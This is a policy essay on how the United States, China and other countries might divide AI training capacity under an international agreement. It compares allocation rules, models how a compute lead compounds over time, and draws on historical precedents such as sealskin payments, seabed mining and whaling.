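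In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

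These accounts include no limits on anyone's training or chips. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, so it was still trying to decide China's share by itself.

### Dividing 100 units of training capacity

Suppose the United States, China and everyone else decided to divide 100 units of training capacity. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, which covered only part of the world's total, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China had 15 percent. The shares have probably changed since then, but the order is unlikely to have. The world has about 8.3 billion people, including about 350 million in the United States and 1.41 billion in China.

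| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else | Who would reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present capacity | 75 | 15 | 10 | China and most other countries |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 79 | The United States |
| Equal thirds | 33 | 33 | 33 | The United States, and large countries left to share the last third |
| Equal shares for 193 UN members | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99 | The United States and China |

Present capacity is the easiest rule to apply, and the naval powers used existing strength in much the same way in 1922. But China would be promising to stay at a fifth of American capacity, and it would remember that American export controls helped produce that ratio. Under the population rule, China would gain only two units, but its capacity would rise from a fifth of America's to four times America's.

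To divide the units equally, the parties must first agree on who gets a share. If India counted separately, it would get about 18 units by population, slightly more than China, but under equal thirds it would compete with some 190 other countries for part of the last third. Three or four reasonable measures produce very different allocations, and Schelling's respondents gave up on proportion and split the tax evenly in the same situation. An even split between the United States and China might be focal for them, as it was in New START. But both sides in that treaty already had comparable arsenals, while here the United States would have to give up most of its lead.

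The dispute over shares is worse if a country's share now affects its abilities later. In the equation that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, progress in AI software depends on research compute raised to the power 0.45. Suppose the United States has 75 units and China 15, their researchers are equally good, and each spends the same proportion of its units on research. American software then progresses about 2.1 times as fast as Chinese software (5^0.45). If American methods become three times as efficient each year, Chinese methods become about 1.7 times as efficient. After three years, American capacity is worth 2,025 of the original units and Chinese capacity 74, so the American advantage has grown from 5:1 to 27:1.

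If AI systems did all the research, labor would depend on computing power too, and American progress would be five times as fast. The ratio after three years would be about 70 to 1. Both calculations depend on good ideas staying in the country that finds them. If the two sides quickly learned each other's methods, through publication or theft, the ratio would stay near 5 to 1. Research may also become harder for the leader as the easier improvements run out.

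In Fearon's model, parties hold out longer when the deals on offer are further apart, and the deals move further apart when the advantage from a larger share compounds. A government that would tolerate 15 percent of the seabed's revenue might refuse 15 percent of training capacity, because it might later lack the power to demand a better share. Short agreements with regular revisions would reduce the loss from a bad share, but a country that had fallen far behind would have less to bargain with at each revision. Sharing the resulting models would do more to stop the gap from growing, but the leader would give away much of what made its share valuable.

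### The case for sharing

The best argument for allocated rights is that AI is worth a great deal now. Antarctic oil was at least three decades from production, but AI companies already have customers. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic sees a market of more than $30 trillion. That figure is promotional, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the expected value of Antarctic oil in 1991. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so a halt would preserve some of AI's value, but it would give up most of what better general models might add.

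Existing investment may also make a ban on AI harder to negotiate than a ceiling. No mine was operating in Antarctica or on the deep seabed when governments settled those disputes. By contrast, seven countries with whaling industries voted against the 1982 halt to commercial whaling, and some of them kept hunting. AI has much more equipment already in use. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, the 20 million H100s in Epoch AI's estimate would cost more than $600 billion, though newer chips deliver the same computing power for less. Owners would resist a rule that made much of this equipment less valuable, but might accept a ceiling near the amount they already had.

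Sharing also gives the parties a way to pay others for their consent. In 1911 the United States paid Canada and Japan in sealskins to stop hunting at sea. Suppose each of the 100 units earns $10 billion a year, the parties divide them by present capacity, and the United States and China hand over 15 percent of their earnings, the rate the United States paid each country in 1911. The rest of the world would receive $135 billion a year on top of the $100 billion from its own units. This would close only a fifth of the gap between what it would earn under the present-capacity rule and under the population rule, but it would be worth far more than the security that a ban offers. The payment could also be in computing time. The parallel system for seabed mining reserved sites for developing countries that had no ships to mine them, whereas a country without AI companies could rent out its reserved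 chips immediately.

It is unclear whether the United States and China would compensate other countries for taking part. Canada and Japan received a share of the sealskins because their hunters could ruin the herd. The Netherlands and Taiwan have comparable leverage over AI, since the industry depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Most other governments could not build a frontier model, so their refusal would matter little to the United States and China unless they were willing to host data centers that inspectors could not enter.
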